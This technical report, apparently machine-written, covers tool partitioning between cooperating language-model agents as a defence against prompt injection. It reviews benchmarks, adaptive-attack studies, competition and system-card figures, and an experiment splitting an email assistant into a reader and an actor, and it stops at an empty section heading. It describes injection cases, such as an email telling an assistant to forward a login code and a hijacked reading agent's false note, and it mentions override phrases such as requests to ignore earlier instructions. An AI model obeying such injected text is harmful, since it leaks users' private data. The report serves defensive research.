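# Separating tools between cooperating language-model agents as a defence against prompt injection

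## Prompt injection and the separation of privileges

Prompt injection is an attack on applications built around a large language model (LLM). The attacker places instructions in text that the model will process, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows them instead of, or in addition to, its user's instructions. Tool partitioning is a defence that changes the application without changing the model. A developer divides the work among several model instances and gives them different tools, so that the instance that reads untrusted text cannot itself send an email, move money or delete a file. Ordinary software enforces the division, so some security properties hold regardless of what the models write.

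### How text becomes action

A language model takes in a sequence of text and continues it. Its context window is the text it can take in at one time. An application puts the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and descriptions of the available tools in that window. A tool is a function, such as reading a file or sending an email, that the application runs when the model outputs a call to it. In this report, an agent is one model instance that can call tools and has its own context and list of tools.

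The model calls a tool by writing a request in an agreed format that names the tool and the values to pass to it. The software parses the request, runs the function and adds the result to the context, and the model continues from there until it writes a final answer. Every action therefore passes through ordinary code, but the model receives the text that leads to the action as one undivided stream that includes the user's request, the developer's rules and a stranger's email.

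Nothing inside a language model separates the instructions it should follow from the rest of its input. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), quoted in ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*, said "there is only ever 'next token'". The agency contrasted prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Programmers can stop SQL injection by sending commands and values to the database separately. A language model has no separate input for values, and the NCSC thinks it very possible that nobody will ever mitigate prompt injection as completely.

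In the earliest cases, the attacker was the person typing. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker without direct access to the application plants instructions where it will later retrieve them. They showed the attack on Bing's chat assistant, which then ran on GPT-4, and on test applications of their own. Text on a web page that the human reader could not see could steer the assistant in the browser's sidebar. They also identified email assistants as a likely target, because an attacker could use a program that reads messages, has access to personal data and can send messages to steal that data or spread the instructions to other inboxes.

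Suppose an email assistant has one tool that reads the inbox and another that sends email. The user asks for a summary of the day's messages. One message, from a stranger, contains a paragraph telling the assistant to find a login code in another message and forward it to an outside address. The software runs the reading tool and puts all the messages into the model's context, which now holds both the user's request and the stranger's. If the model then writes a call to the sending tool with the outside address filled in, the software runs it, because the tool exists and the call is in the right format. The attack works without a stolen password or a software fault, because the user has already given the assistant permission to send email.

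One response is to make the model less likely to write that call, by training or prompting. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) classes these model-level defences as heuristics that give some protection but no guarantee. The alternative is to design the software so that the call would fail even if the model wrote it. Most of the ideas for doing this come from computer security and predate language models.

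### What the design borrows

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an earlier accident much like the email one. In its "nearly true" story, the operators of a commercial timesharing system had given a compiler a licence to write files in its home directory so that it could record statistics on its own use. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had a licence, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

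Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, its own licence and the rights of whoever invoked it, with no way to specify which to use for a given file. He proposed using capabilities, references that both identify a file and carry permission to write to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the debugging file, but a user without rights to the billing file could not supply a capability for it.

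NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025) recommends viewing prompt injection the same way, as the exploitation of an "inherently confusable deputy". However, as The Record reported, the traditional fixes for confused deputies do not apply to LLMs. Hardy's compiler used separate code to write statistics and debugging output, so a programmer could attach a different authority to each. A model has no separate code for its user's wishes and a stranger's, but a developer can still remove one of the model's authorities altogether.

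That is an application of least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), listed among eight design principles: programs and users should hold "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Two others on their list describe how to enforce it. Under fail-safe defaults, a system refuses access unless some rule grants it, so that a forgotten case ends in refusal. Under complete mediation, the system checks every access, every time. For an agent this means a list of permitted tools, in place of a list of forbidden ones, and a check in software before each call. (Saltzer and Schroeder also have a principle named "separation of privilege", but by that they meant a lock that needs two keys.)

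Least privilege is simple to apply to an assistant that only summarises messages, because a summary needs no sending tool. It helps much less when the user asks the assistant to answer the messages that need a reply. That job requires both reading and sending, and a single agent that can do both is as exposed to prompt injection as before, so the job has to be divided between agents.

OpenSSH, the widely used program for logging in to remote computers, had the same problem. Its server process needed superuser rights for as long as a connection lasted, and the same process parsed whatever strangers sent over the network. An exploitable bug in the parsing would therefore give an attacker control of the machine. *Preventing Privilege Escalation* (Provos, Friedl and Honeyman, 2003) splits the process in two. An unprivileged child handles all network traffic and has no access to the file system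 until the user has logged in. A privileged parent, the monitor, has no contact with the network and only handles requests from the child. It keeps a table of the requests it will accept at each stage of the login, and shuts down if the child sends any other. The monitor also gives the child only what it needs. For example, the server proves its identity by signing a value with its private key, so the child can request a signature but never receives the key.

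After the split, about two thirds of the source lines ran without privilege, including those of the supporting libraries. Provos and colleagues reviewed earlier security holes in OpenSSH and found that the separation would have contained them, including a fault in an external compression library that could not have been found by inspecting OpenSSH's own code. Their analysis assumes that an adversary has gained complete control of the child process, so they did not need to estimate how often that would happen.

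They also noted that such a design remains open to attack at the interface between the two halves, where a compromised unprivileged child could send malformed requests to try to make the privileged monitor malfunction. In OpenSSH this interface is narrow. Each request begins with its length and a type number, and the monitor is short enough for developers to read line by line. When both halves are language models, the privileged half may receive its requests as prose, and an attacker can then mislead it with a false but plausible sentence, even where a malformed packet would have failed.

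### The argument for partitioning tools

Carried over to language models, privilege separation gives two roles. A reading agent sees untrusted content, meaning text an attacker may have written, and holds no consequential tools. An acting agent holds or directs the consequential tools and does not see the untrusted content directly. The case for the arrangement rests on a short argument:

1. An agent affects the outside world only by writing a tool call that the software then runs.
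2. The software keeps a register of tools for each agent, and runs a call only if the register of the agent that wrote it contains the tool.
3. The register sits in the software, outside every context window, and nothing that an agent reads or writes can change it.
4. Therefore, whatever an agent reads and whatever it writes, the software never runs a call from that agent to a tool missing from its register.

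In symbols, if *T(a)* is the set of tools registered to agent *a*, then for every possible output of *a*, the software runs only calls to tools in *T(a)* on its behalf. This claim is not probabilistic and does not depend on how well the model was trained. It holds even if an attacker controls the model completely, just as the analysis of OpenSSH covered a captured child process. A structural guarantee is a property of this kind, which holds for all outputs of the models provided that the software enforces its rules.

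The proviso matters because each premise can fail in practice. If the reading agent may run shell commands, it can probably send mail even without a tool that has "send" in its name. If it can edit the configuration file that holds the register, premise 3 fails. Premise 1 fails less obviously when the application displays the agent's answer and automatically loads an image from an address in it. The agent can write private data into that address, and the request for the image then sends the data out. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues mention embedded links as a risk of this sort.

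Even if all the premises hold, the conclusion covers only the calls an agent makes itself and leaves open whether another agent will make the same call on its behalf. Suppose the email assistant is split into a reading agent and an acting agent, and the reading agent passes on a note about which messages need an answer. The stranger's message takes over the reading agent, whose note now says that the user wants the login code forwarded. The acting agent never sees the stranger's message. It reads the note and calls the sending tool. The software runs the call because that tool is in the acting agent's register, so the code is leaked even though both registers worked as designed.

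Any path by which information passes from one agent to another is a channel, whether or not the designer intended it. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that every mechanism shared by several users is a potential path for information between them. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, a survey by Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026), describes earlier experiments in which one compromised agent passed malicious instructions to others. According to the survey, the failure begins when a system treats messages between agents as trusted by default.

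For that reason, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues ask for more than withholding tools. Under their guiding principle, once an agent has taken in untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger any consequential action. The agent's tools must not be able to do damage, and its outputs must not manipulate later steps. One way to achieve this is to limit what the agent can pass on. In one of their examples, a user wants this month's invoices sent to the accounts department. The system starts a separate model instance for each file, and each instance may answer only yes or no to whether the file is an invoice. An attacker can still get a malicious file counted as an invoice, but could have achieved the same by submitting a real one. In a related design, the dual LLM pattern, the acting agent handles placeholders for values that it never reads.

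Narrow channels between agents limit the tasks they can do. An agent that receives only a yes or no can sort invoices but can't answer a letter. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept this limitation. They think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees with the current class of language models, so they propose agents that are deliberately prevented from doing arbitrary tasks.

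### Agents that judge and agents that lack the means

The phrase "multi-agent defence" also covers a different design, in which additional agents read the text and decide whether it is an attack. *A Multi-Agent LLM Defense Pipeline Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2025) presents two versions. In the first, a coordinator classifies each query before it reaches the main model and refuses suspicious ones. In the second, a guard checks each of the main model's answers before the user sees it. In tests of 55 attacks in eight categories on applications built on ChatGLM-6B and Llama2-13B, 20 to 30% of attempts succeeded against the undefended systems and none succeeded against the defended ones.

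The zero attack success rate is weaker evidence than it appears. Only 200 of the 400 runs behind it had the defence switched on. A simple filter, with patterns taken from the same collection of attacks, also scored zero, so the test could not show whether the pipeline of agents works better than a filter. Both models were old by 2025, and Hossain and colleagues say that legitimate queries kept working but give no rate. They also leave open how the pipeline would perform against injections written specifically for it.

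A better test would not remove the difference in kind between detecting injections and separating tools. A detecting agent reads the attacker's text, and its verdict is one more model output. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge that detectors make attacks harder, since an attacker must deceive two models, but call them fundamentally heuristic. One way to classify a system is to ask what it would still prevent if every model in it produced the worst output it could. A detector would let the attack through, while a reading agent without a sending tool still could not send anything. The two designs can be combined, for instance by placing a detector on the channel between the reading agent and the acting agent. The detector may make successful attacks rarer, but it does not change what the software rules out.

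### How researchers measure a defence

Researchers have to measure the risk from attacks that the software does not rule out. They usually report the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches their goal. An assistant could score a perfect zero by doing nothing, so studies also report utility, the share of legitimate tasks that the system completes.

Many studies in this field use *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark built at ETH Zurich and the company Invariant Labs. It simulates four environments with 74 tools in total: an office workspace with email, calendar and files; the chat program Slack; a travel agency; and a bank. Each environment has user tasks and injection tasks, which are the attacker's goals. One injection task in the workspace is to send a security code to the attacker's address, which is almost the same as the example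 above. The benchmark pairs every user task with every injection task in the same environment.

| Environment | User tasks | Injection tasks | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

For each pair, the benchmark places the attacker's text where an outsider could plausibly write and the agent will read during the user's task, such as the body of an email. The agent's tools change the state of a simulated inbox or bank account, and a short program then checks the result, for example whether the money moved or the email was sent. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as judge because an injection that fooled the agent might also fool the judge.

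The benchmark measures benign utility (tasks solved with no attack present), utility under attack (pairs of user and injection tasks in which the agent solves the user's task without adversarial side effects) and the targeted attack success rate. A low attack success rate can reflect a model's lack of ability, since weak models often failed to carry out the attacker's goal even when the injection had worked on them. More capable models tended to be easier to attack. The benchmark therefore also lets researchers run an injection task as if the user had asked for it. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) notes that this gives a baseline for whether the agent could do the task at all.

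The choice of attack matters as much as the choice of model. A fixed attack comes from a list that predates the defence, while an adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of it. Debenedetti and colleagues warn that it is extremely easy to build a defence that stops any specific attack and nothing else. In their tests, repeating the user's request after every tool call worked reasonably well against their injection, but would probably not withstand one that told the model to disregard later instructions. Their own "adaptive" attack uses the best of four ready-made prompts for each pair of user task and injected task. This raised the attack success rate by about ten percentage points, but the attack is still a good deal weaker than one written by someone who has studied the defence.

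AgentDojo tests a tool filter, a rudimentary relative of tool partitioning. Before the agent sees any untrusted content, the model picks the tools that the user's task requires, and the software disables the others. With GPT-4o, the filter brought the attack success rate down to 7.5%; in a separate test without added defences, the same style of injection succeeded in 47.7% of cases. These scores come from 2024 models and have dated more than the pattern behind them. In many pairs of user task and attack, the user's task only requires reading data while the attack requires writing it, so the filter removes the tools the attack needs. In 17% of pairs, the tools for the user's task are enough for the attack too, and the filter gives no protection. The 7.5% is an average over both groups. A cleverer injection still fails where the necessary tool is missing, but may succeed much more often where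 it is present, so a low average against fixed attacks is a poor forecast of what an adaptive attacker would achieve.

The filter has other gaps that also affect more elaborate designs. It fails when the agent cannot know in advance which tools it will need because each step depends on the result of the last. In a long session, an injection could instruct the agent to wait for a later task that unlocks the right tool. Isolating tools also does not help when the attacker only wants to change the answer, as when hidden text in a hotel listing makes the model recommend that hotel.

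AgentDojo is still in use. According to a 2026 description, it has over 900 combinations of tasks and attacks, and *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) ran its four environments on 13 models from six providers. A newer benchmark, AgentDyn, is especially hard for partitioned designs. According to *StepGuard* (2026), it adds longer workflows, plans that must change along the way, and helpful instructions from third parties, which an agent ought to act on although its user did not write them. A design that keeps every outside instruction away from the acting agent will fail some of those tasks even with no attacker present.

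## How well models resist injected instructions by themselves

The newest models ignore most, but not all, injected instructions. If models reliably ignored injected instructions, developers could safely give one agent every tool. The benefit of dividing tools between agents therefore depends on how often attacks still succeed, and measured success rates vary widely with the effort testers put into attacking.

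### Training a model to rank its sources

Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, compared LLM applications to an operating system that runs every program in kernel mode, with full access to the machine. They proposed training the model to defer to the more privileged source when instructions conflict. The developer ranks above the user, and the user above text that a tool returns. According to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), which extends the ranking to five levels, the original work trained GPT-3.5 on synthetic examples of such conflicts.

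Unlike a processor, which blocks privileged operations from an ordinary program whatever the program contains, a model trained to rank instructions by source can fail to do so on any given input. The training also depends on correct labels. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) notes that models learn to give more influence to whatever carries a privileged tag, and cites attacks that make tool output look more privileged than it is. Separating agents can cause the same problem without any forgery if the software puts a reading agent's note into the acting agent's context under the user's label. The training then makes the acting agent more likely to follow any injected instructions in the note.

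A second method trains the model to prefer one answer over another. *SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2024) starts from ordinary training examples, each with an instruction and some data, and adds an unrelated instruction to the data. In one sample, the instruction asks for a Python function, the data describe a test for prime numbers, and the added text asks whether dinosaurs exist. The preferred answer is the Python function, and the rejected answer is about dinosaurs. The Direct Preference Optimization algorithm then adjusts the model to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. A program can produce these samples by joining strings, so nobody has to label them.

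SecAlign also uses special delimiters to separate instructions from data, and a filter removes them from untrusted text. The filter is ordinary software, so it can guarantee that an attacker never inserts a genuine delimiter, but nothing guarantees what the model does with the remaining text. *May I have your Attention?* (2025), a paper on breaking defences of this type, reports that SecAlign had reduced the success rate of both hand-written attacks and attacks found by GCG, an automated search for effective strings, to almost 0%.

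### Twelve defences against adaptive attacks

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences, most of which were originally reported to have near-zero attack success rates. Ten mainly target prompt injection, and the other two target jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get forbidden output.

In their automated attacks, a program repeatedly proposes candidate texts, scores the defended system's response to each, and revises the promising texts. They built versions based on gradients, reinforcement learning and evolutionary search, and chose the one they thought most likely to work against each defence. They also held an online competition with more than 500 human attackers.

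| Defence | Method | Success of automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Delimiters set trusted text apart | above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | The user's request appears again after the untrusted text | above 95% |
| Meta SecAlign | Preference training | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | A separate detector | above 90% |
| PIGuard | A separate detector | 71% |
| MELON | A second run with a different request, to compare tool calls | 76%; 95% when the attacker knew the design |

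AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time against Meta SecAlign and as little as 1% of the time against the two prompting defences. On a selected subset of scenarios and defences, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, and the human attackers collectively succeeded every time.

These percentages do not predict how often a stranger's first email would work, because the attack program could try repeatedly and learn from the responses. For the detectors, it also received their confidence scores. Nasr and colleagues allowed large computing resources because they were testing whether each defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break. They also warn that the scores may not be comparable between defences. Still, the results show that a near-zero score on a fixed list of attacks is very weak evidence of security. None of the 12 defences works by taking tools away from the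 agent, so the results are not evidence against structural guarantees.

### A public competition against 13 models

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a large test of models without added defences. The security company Gray Swan AI ran a three-week public competition with $40,000 in prizes, in collaboration with several AI developers and the British and American government AI institutes. The 464 participants made 271,588 injection attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded.

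The organisers wrote 41 scenarios: 18 for agents that use tools in areas such as shopping or home automation, 15 for coding agents and 8 for agents that operate a screen. The main results cover 37 of them, because four belonged to a trial round. Each scenario specifies the user's task, where the attacker's text goes and the harmful action. In one, the user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the attacker controls the body of a marketing email. The attacker wins if the assistant marks a message about a critical deadline as read and leaves it out of the summary. All the harmful actions are related to the agent's task in this way, so a filter that removes only unneeded tools, such as AgentDojo's, might often leave the tool the attacker needs.

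An attack usually had to pass two checks to count as successful. Software tested whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model judged whether the agent's final answer concealed it. Seven scenarios used only the software check, and two used only the language model.

Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 1.0%, Claude Haiku 4.5 at 1.3% and Kimi K2 at 4.8%. Newer models have since replaced most of these. How a model was trained seemed to matter more than its general ability, since the correlation between attack success and scores on a test of scientific knowledge was weak and not statistically significant.

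These rates understate how often agents take harmful actions, because they exclude most attacks that the agent carried out but failed to hide. A leaked login code does the same damage whether or not the agent mentions it afterwards. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those also passed the concealment check, which gives the 8.5% rate. For Claude Opus 4.5, 23.7% of harmful actions passed the check, so it must have taken the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts.

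In other respects the rates are too high, because participants could read the whole conversation before writing their text and knew exactly which tool call they needed. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, not as an estimate of real-world rates. They also switched off the filters that some companies put around their models, and ran most models without their step-by-step reasoning mode. The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity.

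For every model, the number of successful attacks grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so participants were not running out of ideas. Attackers succeeded at least once against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. One of the models was a 70-billion-parameter SecAlign model trained specifically to resist injections. Dziemian and colleagues later collected 217 successful attacks against it, with at most nine from any scenario, so it must have failed in at least 25 scenarios.

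The researchers then replayed 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded against every other model, at rates between 44% and 81%. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, never worked on Claude Opus 4.5. One template, with minimal changes, succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models. Such transfer is a problem for any design that relies on an attacker having to fool two models in a row. A text that fools a strong reading agent will probably also fool a weaker acting agent if it reaches that agent intact.

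Dziemian and colleagues conclude that better training is not enough. They call for architectures that limit what agents can do and keep untrusted input away from control flow (the choice and order of tool calls).

### What developers report about newer models

Developers report much better figures in their system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 dates from July, and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes its results on a Gray Swan benchmark. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, gives results for 1,810 attacks collected from Gray Swan's competitions and for attacks by GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker. The GPT-Red rates below are 100% minus the defence rates in the card.

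| Model | Test | Attempts allowed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan, in Anthropic's card | 1 | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan, in Anthropic's card | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, in Anthropic's card | 1 | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, in Anthropic's card | 15 | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan, in OpenAI's card | 15 | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan, in OpenAI's card | 15 | 8.5% |
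| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-Red, indirect injections | 1 | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-Red, indirect injections | 1 | 0.21% |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's figures are not directly comparable. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 20.0% within 15 attempts in Anthropic's card and 27.0% in OpenAI's, so the two tests must have differed in their attacks or settings.

The Gray Swan attacks in OpenAI's card are a fixed set that people adapted to earlier models, not to GPT-6 Astra. GPT-Red is closer to an adaptive attacker. It learned by self-play to find weaknesses that training can then repair, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026). However, OpenAI also used the GPT-Red approach to train Astra, so the 0.21% measures resistance to the kind of attacker Astra was trained against. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* adds that such figures count successful attempts in OpenAI's test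 environments and do not give the probability of a breach in real use.

Companies also choose which results to publish. In June 2026, VentureBeat compared the main developers and found that Anthropic reported results for four kinds of agent and for repeated attempts, OpenAI gave a single score against known attacks for GPT-5.5, and Google had published no injection results for Gemini 3. An independent tracker from Gray Swan has since provided some of the missing results. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that, within 15 attacks, attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. Anthropic's models did nearly as well as Google's. Switching models can therefore greatly change the risk, even if the application's design stays the same.

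In some recent tests, models resisted every attack. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that Claude Opus 5, used as a browser agent, resisted the attacks in all 129 of Anthropic's test scenarios. GPT-5.5 also had an attack success rate of 0% on fixed attacks in an experiment on chained agents described later. However, *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a case where this result did not last. An outside firm tested Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, on 72 scenarios with ten runs each, and no attack succeeded. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then wrote a targeted attack that worked in roughly 60 to 80% of a small number of trials.

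Both results can be correct. Zero successes in 720 runs would put the true attack success rate below about 0.4% with 95% confidence if the runs had been independent random draws from all possible attacks. But an attacker doesn't choose attacks at random, and needs to find only one that works.

### What repetition does to a small rate

Even a low rate gives limited protection against an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

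1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 0.1% and *n* = 1,000, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. The attacker has an even chance after 693 attempts. In the experiment described in the next section, the baseline success rate against an undivided email assistant running gpt-5-mini was 2.83%, and at that rate about 24 attempts would give the attacker an even chance. Emails cost little to send, so neither number is much of an obstacle.

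Published results for repeated attempts show how far the assumption of independence holds. The table adds two older models to Anthropic's figures above. The results for Claude Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Those for Claude Opus 4.6 come from VentureBeat and cover the model as an agent operating a graphical interface without extra safeguards.

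| Model | Success in 1 attempt | Attempts | Predicted if independent | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

The formula overestimates the risk every time. One likely reason is that the single-attempt rate is an average over easy and hard targets. Attacks on the easy ones succeed early, and further attempts against the hard ones achieve little. In the extreme case, a rate of 0.1% could mean that the attack always succeeds against one target in a thousand and never against the rest, so repeating it against the same target would add nothing. The results for Claude Opus 4.6 again show how much targets can differ, since it resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained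 coding environment.

Attempts may also depend on each other in ways that help the attacker. Someone who learns from each failure has a better chance on the next attempt, which is how the adaptive attacks of Nasr and colleagues work. Successful attacks can also be reused. Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks against the same Claude and GPT models, and at least half worked again, although only a small percentage of all the original attempts had succeeded. An attacker can therefore test texts privately on a copy of the assistant and send the one that works to a thousand people. The average success rate over all the texts anyone might write is a poor predictor of how often that one will succeed.

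### A proof that some prompt will work

In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2023) give a theoretical reason to doubt that training can ever remove the risk. Within the Behavior Expectation Bounds framework, they prove that if a model has any finite probability of showing a behaviour, there are prompts that trigger it, with a probability that increases with prompt length. Training that makes a behaviour rarer without removing it therefore doesn't make the model safe against adversarial prompts.

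The idea behind the proof is to treat the model as a mixture of two components, a badly behaved one with weight *α* and a well-behaved one with weight 1 − *α*. The prompt then acts as evidence about which component is writing. If a sentence is more typical of the badly behaved component, the continuation shifts towards that component, just as evidence shifts a probability under Bayes's rule. In a simplified version, each well-chosen sentence multiplies the odds by e^β, where *β* measures how easily the prompt can tell the two components apart. After *n* sentences, the odds in favour of bad behaviour are

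*α* / (1 − *α*) × e^(βn)

With *β* = 1 and *α* = 0.001, bad behaviour becomes the more likely outcome after seven sentences. If training makes *α* a thousand times smaller, the attacker needs fourteen sentences. Under this model, better training therefore helps relatively little, and only *α* = 0 stops the attack.

The result depends on the assumptions that the model updates like such a mixture, that each further sentence still favours the bad component, and that the attacker can choose the prompt and make it long enough. The last assumption fits jailbreaks, which Wolf and colleagues cite as a demonstration of their result. It fits prompt injection less well, because the attacker writes only part of the context and the developer's and user's instructions remain in it.

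The theorem also shows only that a successful prompt exists, and finding it could take an attacker ten attempts or ten billion. It is compatible both with Claude Opus 4.5 resisting every attack in 24 of the competition's scenarios and with Gemini 2.5 Pro failing in all 37. The theorem is therefore a good argument against promising that a trained model will never follow an injection, but it is almost no help in estimating how often a particular model will. It does not affect a tool register, which works even if the model is certain to write the forbidden call.

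### Why resistance still matters

Models have become much better at resisting injected instructions, and one could argue that the remaining risk will soon be too small to justify dividing an application. GPT-Red's success rate fell by a factor of about 18 between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic's own figures more than halved between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, which were released about two months apart. A lower success rate also forces an untargeted attacker to make more attempts, and failed attempts give defenders more chances to notice. This may be enough protection for an assistant that can do little harm.

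The case for relying on a model's own resistance is much less convincing for an agent that can move money, because the best rates come from fixed attacks or from an attacker that the developer also used in training. Such a test may be a poor guide to how a model handles a determined attacker, as Claude Code's 0% rate shows.

But partitioned systems also need resistant models. When a design lets free text reach the acting agent, as with the reading agent's false note about the login code, the register still limits which tools that agent can call. Whether the agent misuses those tools depends on how well its model resists injected instructions.

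## An email assistant split into a reader and an actor

Cheng and Tsao (2026), two researchers at the security company Trend Micro, built an assistant very similar to the invented one that leaked a login code through a reading agent's note. In *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, they gave one agent the emails and another the tool for sending email, then replayed 649 attacks that had all worked on an assistant that wasn't split. Two attacks still worked after the split, and none did when the reading agent also had to write its summaries in a fixed format. Software enforces only part of that result, and the rest depended on how the model behaved in its two roles.

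### Two agents and a summary

The experiment ran on OpenClaw, an open-source platform where developers can run several agents and give each its own tools. Both agents used OpenAI's gpt-5-mini.

| Agent | What it reads | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| Reading agent ("Reader") | The raw emails | `store_summary` |
| Acting agent ("Actor") | The stored summary | `get_pending_summary`, `send_email`, `store_result` |

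The reading agent receives the emails and calls `store_summary` with its summary. The acting agent then calls `get_pending_summary`, and the software adds the stored summary to the acting agent's context. The acting agent has no tool for opening emails, so the summary is its only information about the inbox when it decides whether to send anything.

In the full version, the reading agent writes the summary in JSON, a text format that puts values into named fields. The fields are the sender, the subject, a summary of the body and a list of action items. A validator, here a short program that searches text for fixed patterns, then checks the summary for email addresses, fragments of tool calls and phrases common in injections, such as requests to ignore earlier instructions. Cheng and Tsao ran the validator in audit mode, which let every summary through, to measure how often injected content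 got that far. The validator therefore did not contribute to the zero result.

The JSON format fixes the shape of the message but hardly limits its content, because the body summary and the action items hold free text. The reading agent also fills in the sender, so an attacker who controls that agent could make it name the user's manager. Ordinary code could have copied the sender from the email's header. The list of action items is an especially convenient place for an injected instruction because it is meant to hold tasks.

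### Attacks from a public contest

The attacks came from LLMail-Inject, a contest that Fay, Abdelnabi and colleagues at Microsoft, the Institute of Science and Technology Austria and ETH Zurich ran from December 2024 to February 2025. (Cheng and Tsao credit Greshake and colleagues instead.) Microsoft's Security Response Center published the rules in *Announcing the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2024). Each participant played an outsider who could send an email to a simulated user. The user then made an ordinary request to the assistant, such as to summarise the latest messages about a project. The participant won if the assistant made a particular tool call that the user had not requested.

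The contest had 40 levels, one for each combination of four scenarios, two models (GPT-4o mini and Microsoft's Phi-3-medium) and five defences. One defence was Spotlighting, which marks outside text as data. Two others screened for attacks, one with a trained classifier and the other with a second language model. TaskTracker checked the model's internal state for signs that the model had drifted from the user's task, and the last defence combined the other four. Participants knew which defence they faced. MSRC's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2025) reports that 621 people registered and made 370,724 submissions, and that the two highest-scoring teams each solved 36 levels.

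A second round with stronger defences began in March 2025. Cheng and Tsao started from the submissions to both rounds and narrowed them down.

| Stage of selection | Attacks remaining |
|---|---|
| All submissions | 461,640 |
| Successful in the first round | 41,173 |
| Unique email bodies | 22,899 |
| Successful against a single gpt-5-mini agent | 649 |

This selection leaves out every attack that beat the second round's defences. Those defences included a blocklist designed to stop the earlier winning texts and their paraphrases, so the excluded attacks may well have been harder to stop.

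Of the 22,899 payloads, 2.83% succeeded against the single agent, which both read the emails and had the tool for sending them. The success rate was lowest (1.46%) when the agent summarised two emails and highest (7.13%) when it had to search the mailbox to answer a question. The average depends heavily on which levels contestants had solved most often. The published rates imply that about 10,200 payloads came from the scenario with the lowest rate and only about 1,600 from the one with the highest.

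Cheng and Tsao compare the 2.83% with a rate of about 2% for GPT-4o mini behind all the contest's defences, and conclude that gpt-5-mini alone already matches that combination. The comparison is loose. It makes gpt-5-mini look worse than it is because their payloads had all succeeded at least once, whereas a success rate for the contest itself also has to count failed drafts. But it also favours gpt-5-mini, because contestants had written their emails for GPT-4o mini and Phi-3-medium, and nobody had tried to beat gpt-5-mini.

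### Four configurations

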